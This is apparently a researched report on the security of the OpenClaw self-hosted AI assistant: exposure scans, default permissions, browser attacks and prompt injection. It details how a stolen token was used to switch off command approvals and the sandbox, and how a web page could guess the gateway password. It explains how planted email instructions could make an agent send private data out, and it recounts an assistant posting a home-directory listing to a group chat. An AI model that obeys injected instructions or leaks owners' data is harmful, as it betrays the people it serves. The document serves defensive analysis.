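The query also covered only four ports, and all but 65 of its results came from port 18789. In February, Hunt.io had found only 47.3% of panels on that port. If the share was the same in March, the full number would have been about 133,000, almost exactly the February figure. The port limit alone could therefore have produced the apparent fall, though the estimate isn't reliable, because owners' habits may have changed and Hunt.io could have counted some machines several times.

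Censys's own count of control panels, however, rose from two on 11 January, six days after the first release that included one, to 85,478 on 7 April. The April count was about a third higher than the one CyberDesserts got from the same scanner's data a week earlier. SecurityScorecard had noticed the same trend in February. Its threat intelligence chief, Jeremy Turner, said that exposure normally declines after the first scan for a vulnerability, as owners apply patches, but that OpenClaw's kept rising because new users kept arriving.

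The number of exposed gateways probably fell later. If Censys counted panels the same way throughout, it dropped by more than a third, from 85,478 to just over 54,000. Sabin doesn't date the lower figure separately, though the survey's total for AI tools runs to July. The cause is also unclear. Owners may have secured their gateways, moved them behind tunnels, or lost interest and switched them off. Meanwhile, exposure of AI tools in general was still growing, by 63% in the nine months to July.

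### Countries, hosts and versions

The United States and China lead every breakdown, but the order varies.

| Source | Countries | Hosting companies |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, 31 January | United States first, then China and Singapore | Alibaba at least 30% |
| Hunt.io, early February, 2,500 addresses | United States 35.6%, China 25.9%, Germany 6.6%, Singapore 6.5% | DigitalOcean 35.2%, Alibaba 26.4%, Tencent 12.3% |
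| SecurityScorecard, February | China 37% | Alibaba 45% |
| CyberDesserts, 31 March | Not given as shares | Tencent 22%, Alibaba 19%, Baidu 9% |
| fanweixiao, undated | China 57%, United States 25% | Not given |

China's share may have grown as OpenClaw became popular there, but no single scanner has published figures over time that would show it. Censys warned that its view of the internet probably exaggerated Alibaba's share. SecurityScorecard's hosting figures are even less reliable. A detailed list in the same study puts Tencent ahead of Alibaba, and its entries add up to 7,122 addresses, although the stated total is 4,574. A hosting company's nationality also doesn't establish the owner's nationality or even the server's location, since Hunt.io found some of Alibaba's gateways in the United States. Many owners on Chinese clouds may not have seen the security warnings published in English,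 as CyberDesserts suggests, but a scan can't show whether they had.

An early map said to show OpenClaw's spread was a map of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2015. Bitsight's researchers discovered this after they thought its clusters looked odd.

Hunt.io found 98.6% of its sample on commercial hosting and only 20 addresses on the networks of ordinary internet providers. Most exposed gateways therefore run on rented servers that someone set up deliberately, and few run on home computers. Technology, which includes the hosting companies, stood out most among business sectors in Bitsight's data, but some gateways were in healthcare, finance, government and insurance.

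A panel's page title roughly indicates its version. In Hunt.io's results, 68.9% of panels were still titled Clawdbot, 22.3% Moltbot and 8.8% OpenClaw. About a week later, SecurityScorecard found 39.5% Clawdbot, 38.5% Moltbot and 22.0% OpenClaw among its 23,505 active panels. Owners were evidently updating or installing newer versions, though Bitsight was puzzled that the number of Moltbot panels was rising after the project had dropped that name.

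A gateway with the current title may still be out of date, because every later version has the same title. An old title means that the software predates the first version named OpenClaw, and according to Cruz, owners could turn authentication off entirely in those earlier versions. So about 78% of SecurityScorecard's active panels, or some 18,300, ran software that still allowed this. It is unknown how many owners had done it. Hunt.io showed that scanners could date installations more precisely from the names of the panel's script files, which change with each build, but it published no breakdown by build.

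### What no scan can see

Counts of exposed gateways leave out those that listen only on loopback, those behind a home router or firewall that blocks incoming traffic, and those that their owners reach through an SSH tunnel or a private network such as Tailscale. Nobody knows how many of these exist, so the counts can't show what share of all owners had exposed their gateways. A rise in the counts could simply mean that there are more users with the same habits.

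Counts miss some gateways that are reachable from the internet. With a Cloudflare Tunnel, the owner's machine connects out to Cloudflare, which publishes the panel at a web address. Anyone who knows that address can open the panel unless the owner adds a login, but a scanner working through IP addresses won't find it on the owner's machine. SecurityScorecard identified 460 gateways behind Cloudflare. Censys noted that no authoritative figure exists for the total.

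A company that scans its own addresses also won't find an assistant that an employee runs on a private cloud account, even if the assistant holds the employee's work passwords. CyberDesserts gives this as a reason to ask what a clean scan covered.

Moving a gateway from port 18789 to port 443 behind a proxy also removes it from a count like CyberDesserts', although strangers can still reach the panel. Returning it to loopback is safer because strangers can no longer connect to it directly. In both cases the assistant keeps access to the same files, passwords and accounts, and can run the same commands. The machine may also hold other valuable data. CyberDesserts found database software on thousands of the hosts it counted, but did not know whether the databases held anything.

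## What the assistant may do by default

By default, OpenClaw limits who can reach the assistant but places few limits on what it can then do. In October 2026, OpenClaw called its settings "conservative defaults" and told owners who kept them that they were "in good shape". Its examples were the defaults for the network address, unknown senders and group chats. In July, it had called unrestricted command execution "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups".

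Several of these values changed during 2026, and some depend on how the owner installed the program. A claim about "the default" therefore needs to specify the version and type of installation. People disagreed about the bind address largely because they left these details out.

### Whether the gateway listens on every network

In February, SecurityScorecard's researchers claimed that OpenClaw by default "binds its control interface to all network interfaces", as SiliconANGLE put it, but Censys had reported that the software listens only locally by default.

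Censys is right that OpenClaw uses the loopback address by default when installed directly on a machine. In *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a reviewer found the line of code that selects the address in version 2026.2.6-3, the current release at the time. The program looks for an address on the command line, then in the settings file, and uses loopback if it finds neither. The reviewer sides with the project, but the code is public, so anyone can check this. OpenClaw's documentation of 25 January gives the same default, so older software doesn't explain SecurityScorecard's claim.

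In a container, though, the owner can't reach a gateway from the host if it listens on the container's own loopback address. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, a change from around the start of March, added an explanation of this to the Dockerfile, the recipe for the container image. The image started the gateway on loopback "for security", and users who needed access from the host could switch to 0.0.0.0 and set a token or password.

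OpenClaw's ready-made Docker setup switched to the wider address by default. According to the February review, the Compose file, which describes how to start the containers, already used it. As of September, OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* gives the same default for the setup script, so that the owner's browser can reach the panel. OpenClaw's manual instructions from May also set the wider address.

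By April, according to a comment in the source code of OpenClaw (2026), the gateway listened on 0.0.0.0 rather than loopback if it detected a container and the owner had set no bind address. OpenClaw's October overview confirms that container images "default to an exposed bind". Yet the September edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still describes loopback as the default inside a container, so an owner who relies on that page could wrongly think the gateway accepts only local connections.

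| Installation | Default address | Does SecurityScorecard's claim fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the machine, January to October | Loopback | No |
| Docker image started by hand, around March | Loopback inside the container | No |
| Official Docker setup, February to September | Every network the container is on | Yes |
| Any detected container with no address set, from April | 0.0.0.0 | Yes |

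A gateway listening on 0.0.0.0 inside a container is reachable from the internet only if Docker also publishes the port. A plain `18789:18789` mapping normally publishes it on all of the host's addresses. A stranger would usually still need a token or password, because the February code refused to start a gateway on an address beyond localhost without one. By default, the April code also restricted the panel to browser pages loaded from localhost. That restriction works on browsers, but a script can claim to come from any page, so the token is the more important barrier.

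Nobody has published the share of exposed gateways that run in containers, so the effect of the Docker default on the scan counts is unknown. Hunt.io took the high share of exposed gateways on commercial hosting as a sign that people had installed them on servers intentionally, but someone who deliberately sets up a server with Docker may not have intended to open the port. The Docker default can't explain the proxy cases that O'Reilly traced in January, because the gateway in those cases was still on loopback.

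### Logging in to the gateway

In January, a gateway without a token or password required no login, as the proxy cases showed. OpenClaw warned that any program on the owner's machine could then connect and rewrite the gateway's configuration. According to the February review, the project exempted loopback connections by design because it trusted the local machine.

By around the start of March, OpenClaw's configuration reference listed authentication as required by default. In July a gateway with no valid login method refused all WebSocket connections. Owners can still select a mode called `none`, which OpenClaw reserves for trusted local use and leaves out of the setup prompts.

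Automatic approval of devices on the same machine was still on by default in September, though owners can turn it off with `autoApproveLocal`. Owners who reach the gateway through Tailscale's Serve feature can open the panel with their Tailscale identity instead of the token.

The September settings also include a terminal in the control panel, on by default for users with administrator rights. The sample configuration on the same page turns it off, which could mislead an owner who only skims. The terminal opens a shell on the host machine and passes on the gateway's environment variables, where owners often keep API keys. An intruder with administrator rights in the panel could therefore run commands without tricking the model. OpenClaw blocks the terminal only for agents whose sandbox mode is `all`, which the owner has to choose.

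### Running commands

Several settings together determine whether the assistant can run a command. The tool profile determines whether the model gets a command tool. The `security` setting permits every command, only listed ones, or none, and `ask` controls whether the owner has to approve a command before it runs. The `host` setting selects where the command runs.

In July the defaults were `security="full"` and `ask="off"`, so an assistant with the command tool could run any command without a prompt. A paired Mac normally had the same values, though its owner could set stricter rules. OpenClaw describes the lack of prompts as "intentional UX" (user experience).

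It is less clear when this became the default. The January documentation lists "Execute arbitrary shell commands" first among the assistant's abilities but doesn't say whether the owner has to approve them. The February review claims that tools needed human confirmation by default. It cites line numbers for its neighbouring claims about the bind address and login, but for this one it refers only generally to tool policies. OpenClaw's 10 March documentation covers approvals in the same list where the July edition states the permissive default, but it doesn't give a default. Either OpenClaw loosened the setting in the spring or the February claim was wrong.

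#### The March restriction

A widely reported change in March, however, narrowed what new installations could do by default. From version 2026.3.2, setup gave new local installations the `messaging` tool profile, so they would "no longer start with broad coding/system tools" unless the owner configured them. The release notes list this as a breaking change (OpenClaw, 2026), and OpenClaw's update feed has the same entry. CoClaw (2026), a site with OpenClaw guides and commentary, dates the change to 3 March.

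A newly installed assistant could still hold a conversation, but it couldn't edit files or run commands until its owner widened the profile. The entry covers only new local installations, so earlier ones presumably kept their broader tools.

The `messaging` default may not have lasted. In a later edition of its article, CoClaw ties the default to "that March 2026 release and documentation context". For readers whose assistant only chats, it links to newer guides and the notes for version 2026.6.1.

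The March profile and the July command default are compatible, because the profile removes the command tool and `full` applies once the owner adds it back. An owner who restores the tool because the assistant seems broken would then go from allowing no commands to allowing every command, with no approval step in between.

#### Where commands run

OpenClaw's sandbox was optional in January and still "opt-in" in July. If an owner turns it on, by default each agent gets its own sandbox and uses its tools on a separate folder instead of its usual workspace. OpenClaw also blocks the owner from sharing certain sensitive folders with the sandbox, including the one that holds SSH keys. Elevated mode can still run commands outside the sandbox for people the owner allows.

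Until at least March, setting the command host to `sandbox` could give owners a false sense of safety, because commands still ran directly on the machine if sandboxing itself was off. The built-in security audit reported this only as a warning. By July, OpenClaw had changed this so that a command explicitly sent to a missing sandbox failed. The new default, `auto`, still ran commands on the host machine when sandboxing was off.

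In July, the assistant could change only a short list of settings through its own settings tool. The list included how long the model reasons and whether people in a group have to mention the assistant, but not the rules for command approval. An assistant with unrestricted shell access can get around this limit by editing the settings file directly.

#### Approval options added in the summer

Later releases gave owners more ways to approve commands. In June, codepipelines (2026), a blog on developer tools, described an optional `auto` mode for approvals. In this mode, the gateway applies the owner's rules first. A separate model then reviews low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and the gateway asks a person about anything uncertain.

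OpenClaw's August release notes describe standing approvals for scheduled jobs. The owner can see which job has an approval, the exact command and how often the job has used it. If the owner revokes it, the job needs approval again at its next run. The gateway can also check that a script hasn't changed since the owner reviewed it, though OpenClaw cautions that the software the script depends on may have changed.

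### Files, browser and add-ons

By default, the assistant's file tools can access files outside its workspace, the folder meant for its work. The July documentation lists the setting that would confine them, `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`, as optional. One editing tool, `apply_patch`, is confined to the workspace by default, but that helps little if the assistant can change the same files with a shell command. The security audit checks for a similar mistake, in which an owner blocks the file-editing tools but leaves an unsandboxed shell available.

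OpenClaw's January documentation describes an early example of what this access allows. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the assistant to run `find ~`, which lists everything in the owner's home directory, and share the output. The assistant posted the entire list to a group chat. OpenClaw noted that such a list can reveal project names and the system's layout even if no file contents leak.

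The browser defaults are stricter. The assistant normally uses its own browser profile, separate from the one where the owner is logged in to their accounts. In July, OpenClaw also blocked the browser from private and internal network addresses unless the owner allowed them, so that a web page couldn't easily steer it to a router or an internal company site.

Owners can attach the assistant to their own signed-in Chrome session instead of using the separate profile. solomonneas.dev's *OpenClaw v2026.3.13* (2026), a personal blog post, welcomed this new option. OpenClaw warns that the assistant can then act as the owner on any site the owner's profile can reach. Even the separate profile becomes sensitive once the owner uses it to log in to a bank or phone company.

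OpenClaw seems to have tightened and then loosened its default for add-ons. The notes for version 2026.3.31-beta.1 listed a new default that blocked the installation of a skill or plugin if a built-in scan found dangerous code (OpenClaw, 2026). By July, OpenClaw no longer did this blocking itself and left owners to write their own installation policy. The change matters most for plugins, which run inside the gateway and have its full access.

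### Who can write to it, and where it can write

In both January and July, unknown people who messaged the assistant directly had to go through pairing. To accept messages from anyone, an owner has to choose the `open` policy and add an asterisk to the list of permitted senders. According to the October overview, a few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, are exceptions that trust everyone in the workspace by default.

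In January all direct messages went into one session, so that the owner could continue the same conversation on phone and computer. If the owner had approved several people, the assistant could therefore repeat to one what another had told it. OpenClaw later changed the command-line setup to give each sender a separate session, as the July documentation confirms. The underlying default is still a shared session, so an installation that skips this setup step can still put all senders in one session.

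According to the October overview, groups must be on an approved list by default, and in most cases the assistant responds only when someone mentions it. These rules control who can start a run, but they don't filter everything the model reads. By default, OpenClaw passes on quoted messages and thread history, even from people who aren't allowed to give the assistant orders, so a stranger's text can reach the model when an approved member replies to it. The `contextVisibility` setting can remove most of this text.

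Outgoing messages have fewer limits. By default, an assistant with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and other chat services, as OpenClaw acknowledged in October. A request on WhatsApp can therefore lead the assistant to message someone on Slack. Owners who don't want this have to set a restriction.

OpenClaw tightened some automatic sending in version 2026.2.24. According to OpenClaw (2026), replies in a shared session now go to the service that the current request came from, whereas the gateway could previously fall back on an outdated destination. The release also stopped the "heartbeat", the regular run in which the assistant checks for tasks, from sending messages to the last chat in use by default. Heartbeat messages now stay within the gateway unless the owner chooses a destination.

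### Stored secrets and the August release

OpenClaw stores login tokens for model providers as plain text in its database, according to its September Docker page. These include refresh tokens, which a program can use to obtain new access after the old access expires. A separate folder holds an encryption key, but the key only unlocks records from older versions. Someone who copies the main folder, or a backup of it, therefore has usable logins. OpenClaw tells owners to treat such backups as credentials.

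Encrypting the tokens would solve only part of the problem. The assistant has to use them while its owner is asleep, so the decryption key would probably be on the same machine, and a program running under the owner's account could read both. Encryption would help most if a backup were stolen. For the machine itself, OpenClaw relies on file permissions and recommends encrypting the whole disk. It also removes sensitive values from tool summaries in its logs by default, as it did in January.

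Some reports call the August release version 2.0 and criticize it for leaving the sandbox off and secrets unencrypted. This is consistent with the documentation, which describes an optional sandbox in July and plain-text tokens in September. But neither page mentions the version number or suggests that the August release introduced either default, and the sandbox has been optional since at least January.

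### The hardened baseline

OpenClaw's documentation includes a stricter configuration for owners to copy, called the "hardened baseline". It was there by 10 March, and the July edition has the same settings.

| Setting | Default | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Loopback, or 0.0.0.0 in containers | Loopback |
| Gateway login | Required; setup creates a token | Token |
| Unknown senders | Pairing on most services | Pairing on WhatsApp |
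| Groups | Approved groups, usually with a mention | Any WhatsApp group, but only with a mention |
| Direct-message sessions | Shared, or one per sender after command-line setup | One per sender |
| Tool profile | `messaging` for new local installations in March | `messaging` |
| Commands | Allowed without approval | Denied |
| File tools | Can leave the workspace | Denied |
| Sandbox | Off | Not set |
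| Sending across chat services | Allowed | Not restricted |

For access, the baseline mostly repeats the defaults. Its entry for groups looks more permissive because an asterisk admits every WhatsApp group, although separate rules can limit which members the assistant obeys. The baseline differs much more from the defaults on commands and files. The January documentation had only a "secure baseline" with loopback, a token, pairing and mentions, which did not change the tool settings.

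The hardened baseline removes the tools that a sandbox would confine, so a sandbox is less necessary. But it keeps the messaging profile and doesn't limit sending across services, so a manipulated assistant might still pass on whatever is in its conversations.

The security audit's automatic repair mode closes open groups, restores log redaction and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't change the command settings, so it does not bring an installation to this baseline. After the repair, the assistant could still run any command without asking. The audit does warn about unrestricted execution, a finding OpenClaw calls "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug".

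### Whether a restricted assistant is worth having

Few people would install OpenClaw to run it permanently on the hardened baseline, because an assistant that can't run commands, open files or schedule jobs can do little of what made the software famous. CoClaw gave the argument for broad permissions when it commented on the March change, saying that OpenClaw had promised users "you ask, it acts" and that a new installation that could only talk broke that promise.

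The maintainers base their argument on the assumption of one trusted operator, who could run the same commands without the assistant. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to add approvals or lists of permitted commands only when their circumstances call for them. People also get tired of approving every routine command, which codepipelines gives as the reason for the optional review by a second model.

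By contrast, *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, argues that with the documented defaults, OpenClaw's own controls do almost nothing to contain an incident, and that nobody can deploy the assistant safely without adding outside protection. It also claims that changes to files leave no recorded trail by default. That claim is overstated, because the gateway keeps transcripts that can include command output. But an intruder who can run commands under the same account could alter those transcripts, so they are poor evidence after a takeover.

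Prompt injection is a more serious objection to a default based on trust in the owner, because the assistant may run a command that came from someone else's email. The default suits an assistant that handles only its owner's messages and files, but many owners install one to manage their inbox.

The default also reverses OpenClaw's advice from January and March to "start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it later. The July edition no longer includes that sentence, although its section on the hardened baseline still recommends restoring tools selectively.

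Keeping the assistant useful is a good reason not to ship the hardened baseline to everyone, but a much weaker reason to reject a default between that baseline and the current one. OpenClaw already has most of the features such a default would need. An owner can have a restricted "reader" agent summarise outside content before the main agent sees it, run commands in a sandbox, or approve a scheduled job's exact command once.

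Owners have to put these parts together themselves, and a small mistake can permit more than they intended. For instance, an owner who adds Python to the list of permitted programs may also permit any code the assistant writes on Python's command line. To prevent this, the owner has to turn on another setting, `strictInlineEval`.

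## Web pages that reach a gateway on the owner's own machine

OpenClaw's access defaults rely heavily on the assumption that a connection from 127.0.0.1 comes from the owner. Reverse proxies broke that assumption on servers in January. It could also fail on a laptop with no proxy and no open port, because the owner's web browser runs on the same machine as the gateway and runs code from every site the owner visits. Between late January and late February 2026, researchers published two separate attacks that reached the gateway through the browser.

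### How a web page connects to loopback

Most web pages include JavaScript, which the browser runs on the visitor's computer. If the script opens a connection to localhost, the connection starts and ends on that computer, so a router or network firewall can't block it, and the gateway records the caller's address as 127.0.0.1.

Browsers' same-origin policy normally prevents a page from reading another site's responses unless that site allows it. The policy doesn't cover WebSockets, which OpenClaw's gateway uses for its control connections. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser adds a header naming the page's site, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. The security company depthfirst found that OpenClaw's gateway did not check this header and accepted connections from any site (*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, 2026).

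Checking the header would have worked well against this kind of attack, because a script on a web page can't forge it.

Google was also preparing a permission prompt in Chrome for sites that try to reach local addresses. Branquinho (2026) noted in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* that the prompt was off by default in Chrome 144, the stable version at the time, so his attack ran without triggering it.

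An SSH tunnel would probably not have protected an owner whose gateway ran on a rented server, because while the tunnel is open, a web page in the browser on the owner's laptop can connect through it just as the owner can.

Reaching the gateway was only half of an attack, since the page still needed the token or the password.

### CVE-2026-25253: the link that gave away the token

OpenClaw's control panel could take a gateway's address from the link used to open the panel. It then saved the address, connected to it immediately and sent the owner's gateway token in the first message. depthfirst points out that each step was harmless in isolation. Together, they meant that opening a link with an attacker's server as the gateway sent the token to the attacker.

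Browsers keep each site's stored data away from other sites, so a malicious page could not read the token directly. It only had to open the panel, which could read the token, with the altered address. The attack therefore worked on owners who had already logged in to the panel, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). The owner also had to click a link or visit a page, but did not have to type or approve anything.

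If the gateway was on the public internet and badly configured, the attacker could then log in to it directly. To reach a gateway on loopback, the attacker went through the owner's browser, which "acts as the bridge", according to the advisory. The malicious page, still open in that browser, used the stolen token to open its own WebSocket to localhost.

#### Why the token gave control of the host

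The stolen token carried administrator rights, including the right to change how the gateway approved commands. In its demonstration, depthfirst used the token to turn off the prompts that ask the owner before a command runs. It then set the gateway to run commands directly on the host machine instead of in a container, and ran a harmless command there. The attack did not require a flaw in the sandbox, because anyone with the token could switch the sandbox off.

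This is a weakness in the design as much as in the panel. Approval prompts and sandboxes can restrain a misbehaving model, but they offer little protection from an intruder with the owner's rights over the settings. depthfirst's method also bypassed the model, so a model better at refusing bad instructions would have made no difference. Branquinho instead got the same result by sending the assistant a message asking it to run his commands, which it did.

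depthfirst's account also bears on the disputed history of OpenClaw's command defaults. It says that on 1 February, OpenClaw asked the owner by default before running dangerous commands. That agrees with the February code review and makes it more likely that OpenClaw loosened the setting later, although depthfirst doesn't cite the code that set the default.

#### Who found it, and when OpenClaw fixed it

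Branquinho's company, Ethiack, and depthfirst independently found the leak tracked as CVE-2026-25253, though depthfirst often gets sole credit. Ethiack ran Hackian, its automated hacking agent, against an OpenClaw installation it had set up for testing. Hackian started at 1:21 p.m. UTC on 26 January and confirmed the flaw at 3:05 p.m., and Ethiack reported it to the maintainers that evening. depthfirst also used an automated tool, which traced how data moved through OpenClaw's code, and a depthfirst researcher built the full attack from the result. depthfirst acknowledges that someone else had reported the same bug.

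OpenClaw's developers merged the fix on 28 January. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) says version 2026.1.29, which included the fix, was released on 30 January. Branquinho's post is dated 29 January and links to a working exploit, but he updated the post later and may have added the link after the release. If it was there from the start, the exploit was public about a day before most owners could install the fix.

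MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected.

After the fix, the panel asked the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it. Tokens no longer leaked silently, but an owner could still approve a malicious address. The fix also did not invalidate tokens that had already leaked, so depthfirst advised owners to replace theirs if they suspected theft. An owner who updated but kept a stolen token may have remained at risk, because OpenClaw did not fully close the browser's route to the gateway until late February.

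A later change reduced what a bad link could leak. From version 2026.3.7, published on 8 March, the panel keeps the gateway token only in the current browser tab's memory and deletes copies stored by older versions, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26505*.

### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, published on 26 February 2026, describes an attack, using the example of a developer whose gateway listens only on loopback and requires a password. The attack steals nothing from the control panel. The press named it ClawJacked, but the report does not use that name.

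1. The developer opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page that an attacker has altered.
2. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway on localhost.
3. The script tries one password after another. The gateway had a limit on failed attempts, but connections from loopback were exempt. It neither counted, slowed nor logged those failures.
4. Once a guess succeeds, the script registers itself as a new device. The gateway approves it without asking the owner, because the request comes from the same machine.
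5. The attacker has a session with administrator rights.

The exemptions in steps 3 and 4 existed for the owner's programs, such as the command-line tool and the Mac app, which also connect from localhost.

OpenClaw had apparently added some checking of the site header since January. According to the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the gateway did not enforce the check for some clients other than the control panel. A hostile page could therefore get past it by connecting as one of those clients.

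#### How guessable the password had to be

Oasis measured "hundreds of password guesses per second" from a browser. Its conclusion that a password chosen by a person "doesn't stand a chance" is fair for common passwords but too strong as a general rule. At 500 guesses per second, a script can try a list of 100,000 passwords in a little over three minutes, but trying all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight random lower-case letters would take about 13 years. The script also stops when the owner closes the page.

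The long random token that OpenClaw's setup normally generates was far too hard to guess this way. The advisory therefore lists password authentication as a condition of the attack, along with a password that someone could feasibly guess, a gateway on loopback and a visit to a malicious page. An owner who had replaced the generated token with a very short one may also have been at risk, but the advisory doesn't discuss that case.

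Oasis's opening claim that any website could take over a developer's agent leaves out the password condition, though the rest of its report makes that condition clear. Oasis sells software for controlling what AI agents can access, so it had some interest in making a broad claim. Still, a password was a documented option, and an owner who chose one had no reason to expect that the gateway would allow unlimited guesses.

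#### What Oasis demonstrated

In Oasis's test, a page on an unrelated website guessed the gateway's password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the assistant. Nothing on the screen showed the user that this was happening.

Oasis says an attacker could then have used this access to search the developer's Slack history for API keys, copy files from connected devices, or run commands on those devices, but it does not report doing any of this. These outcomes are plausible, given what depthfirst did with similar rights, but they depend on the owner's setup. An attacker would have gained less from an assistant with no Slack account and no connected devices.

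#### The fix and the disputed severity

Oasis says the developers shipped a fix within 24 hours. According to the advisory, they made three changes:

- The gateway checks the site header for all browser clients that connect to it directly.
- It counts and slows failed logins from web pages, even when they arrive over loopback.
- It no longer silently approves a new device for a web page other than the control panel.

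Any one of these would have stopped or greatly slowed the attack Oasis demonstrated. Non-browser programs on the same machine still faced looser restrictions.

The fixed version is 2026.2.25, according to Oasis and the advisory. Dataconomy gives 2026.2.26 and says OpenClaw released it on 26 February. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the article may have confused the release date with the version number.

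Oasis reports that OpenClaw's team classified the flaw as high severity, but the published advisory labels it moderate overall and describes it as "serious, but conditional". The advisory's record lists two scores, 7.5 under an older version of the scoring system and 5.7 under a newer one. NIST's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, shows 7.5 from VulnCheck under the newer version as well.

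The 5.7 score is hard to defend. It is based on an attack that needs no action from the user and exposes no confidential data, but the advisory says the user has to open a malicious page, and Oasis's attacker could read the gateway's logs and configuration. The 7.5 score fits the described attack better and is still based on the attack being difficult to carry out.

### Reports that merge the two flaws

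The password-guessing flaw is CVE-2026-32025, but several publications give it the number of the January token leak, CVE-2026-25253. Rootshell (2026), a security blog, describes Oasis's attack correctly but uses the token leak's number. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, make the opposite mistake. They describe the malicious link and the stolen token but call this "the ClawJacked vulnerability" and attribute it to the gateway's lenient treatment of loopback connections. That leniency helped a stolen token work on a local gateway, but it did not cause the leak. The key-download flaw that *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* lists under CVE-2026-25253 does not appear in the official record.

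Timing may explain some of the confusion. NIST did not publish the second number in its database until 19 March, three weeks after Oasis's report. Rootshell's post and the preprint by Ying and colleagues appeared before then, when CVE-2026-25253 was the widely known number for a browser attack on OpenClaw.

| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got past the login | The control panel sent out the stored token | A web page guessed the password |
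| What the owner had done beforehand | Logged in to the panel in that browser | Set a guessable password |
| What the owner did during the attack | Clicked a link or opened a page | Opened a page and left it open long enough |
| Did a long random token protect the owner? | No | Yes |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

Confusing ClawJacked with the January flaw, CVE-2026-25253, could lead an owner to think an unsafe installation is safe. Version 2026.1.29 fixed CVE-2026-25253, but a gateway running that version with a weak password would still have been open to Oasis's ClawJacked attack. An owner who reads about password guessing and relies on a strong token could likewise overlook CVE-2026-25253, which a strong token did not prevent.

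TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* is more reliable on this point. It calls Oasis's finding ClawJacked and gives the right version.

### Whether anyone used the attacks on real owners

Sources disagree about whether attackers have exploited the token leak, and none identifies a victim. CISA recorded only a proof of concept in its assessment of 3 February, which MITRE's record includes. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a page that collects data on the flaw, reports that VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 February, but doesn't explain why. The page shows a predicted probability of exploitation of about 0.09%, which is very low for a flaw on such a list.

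Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5584* states that "active exploitation has been observed in the wild" but doesn't describe a case. The security company Cyble suggests that criminals were discussing the flaw on the dark web, which is evidence of interest but not of use. Ying and colleagues write in the past tense that attackers "crafted malicious links", which could be read as a report of real attacks, but they don't name an incident either.

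Exploit Intel lists four public, working demonstrations of the token leak, so an attacker would not have needed much skill. Someone may well have used one against a real owner. VulnCheck's listing makes that more likely but doesn't document a particular theft.

For ClawJacked there is less. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* gives CISA's assessment of exploitation as "none", and Oasis describes only its own laboratory test.

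The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. Researchers often detect attacks with decoy servers that wait for strangers to connect, but these attacks began when a person opened a web page. The gateway also kept no record of failed password guesses before the February fix. An attacker's device might still have appeared in the owner's list of paired devices, and none of the three changes in version 2026.2.25 removed devices that a page had already registered. Owners who had used a weak password therefore had reason to check that list after updating.

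## Private data, untrusted messages and outgoing channels in one agent

Both browser attacks had to reach the gateway and get past its login. An attacker who sends a hostile email can skip both steps because the assistant fetches and reads the message itself. If the model follows the email's instructions, the attacker can use the assistant's tools without seeing the control panel.

### The lethal trifecta

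Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against giving one agent three abilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have put there
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off

When an agent can access private data, read untrusted messages and send data out, anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to make the agent look up private data and send it out. People install assistants like OpenClaw to have all three, so this risk applies to the normal configuration.

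Willison points out that a tool can leak data through any web request, through an image it loads, or through a link that the owner later clicks. Removing the assistant's email tool therefore doesn't close off every outgoing channel. A single connection can also combine private data, untrusted messages and an outgoing channel. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, a connector through which a model could open private code, publish changes and read public bug reports, which anyone can file. An ordinary mailbox comes close to this too, because strangers can write to it, it holds years of private messages, and it can send mail.

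Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. They could do this because they controlled the whole product. The owner of a self-hosted assistant chooses its mailbox, skills and chat apps, and no vendor can close a channel that the owner has opened on purpose.

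### Why the model can't sort instructions by source

Willison also coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping the command and the visitor's text separate. Ying and colleagues argue that agents built on language models have no such separation, because in them "instructions are data". An email reaches the model in the same text as the owner's request.

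Developers can label the parts of that text and train the model to give the owner's part more weight, but training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it. Attackers can also imitate the labels. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which outside text copies the markers that separate a user's words from tool results.

A blanket rule against following instructions in emails would not work well, because owners often want the assistant to follow them. An owner might reasonably say, "Do what the school asks in its email." Whether a sentence counts as information or as an order depends on what the owner meant, and the model has to guess this from the text.

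*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some common defences help. The tests ran GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent read. An automated attacker rewrote the instructions after each failure, for up to 100 runs per user task. The table shows the share of planted instructions the agent carried out at least once, and the share of the user's own tasks it completed without an attack.

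| Defence | Planted orders carried out | User's tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 85.0% |
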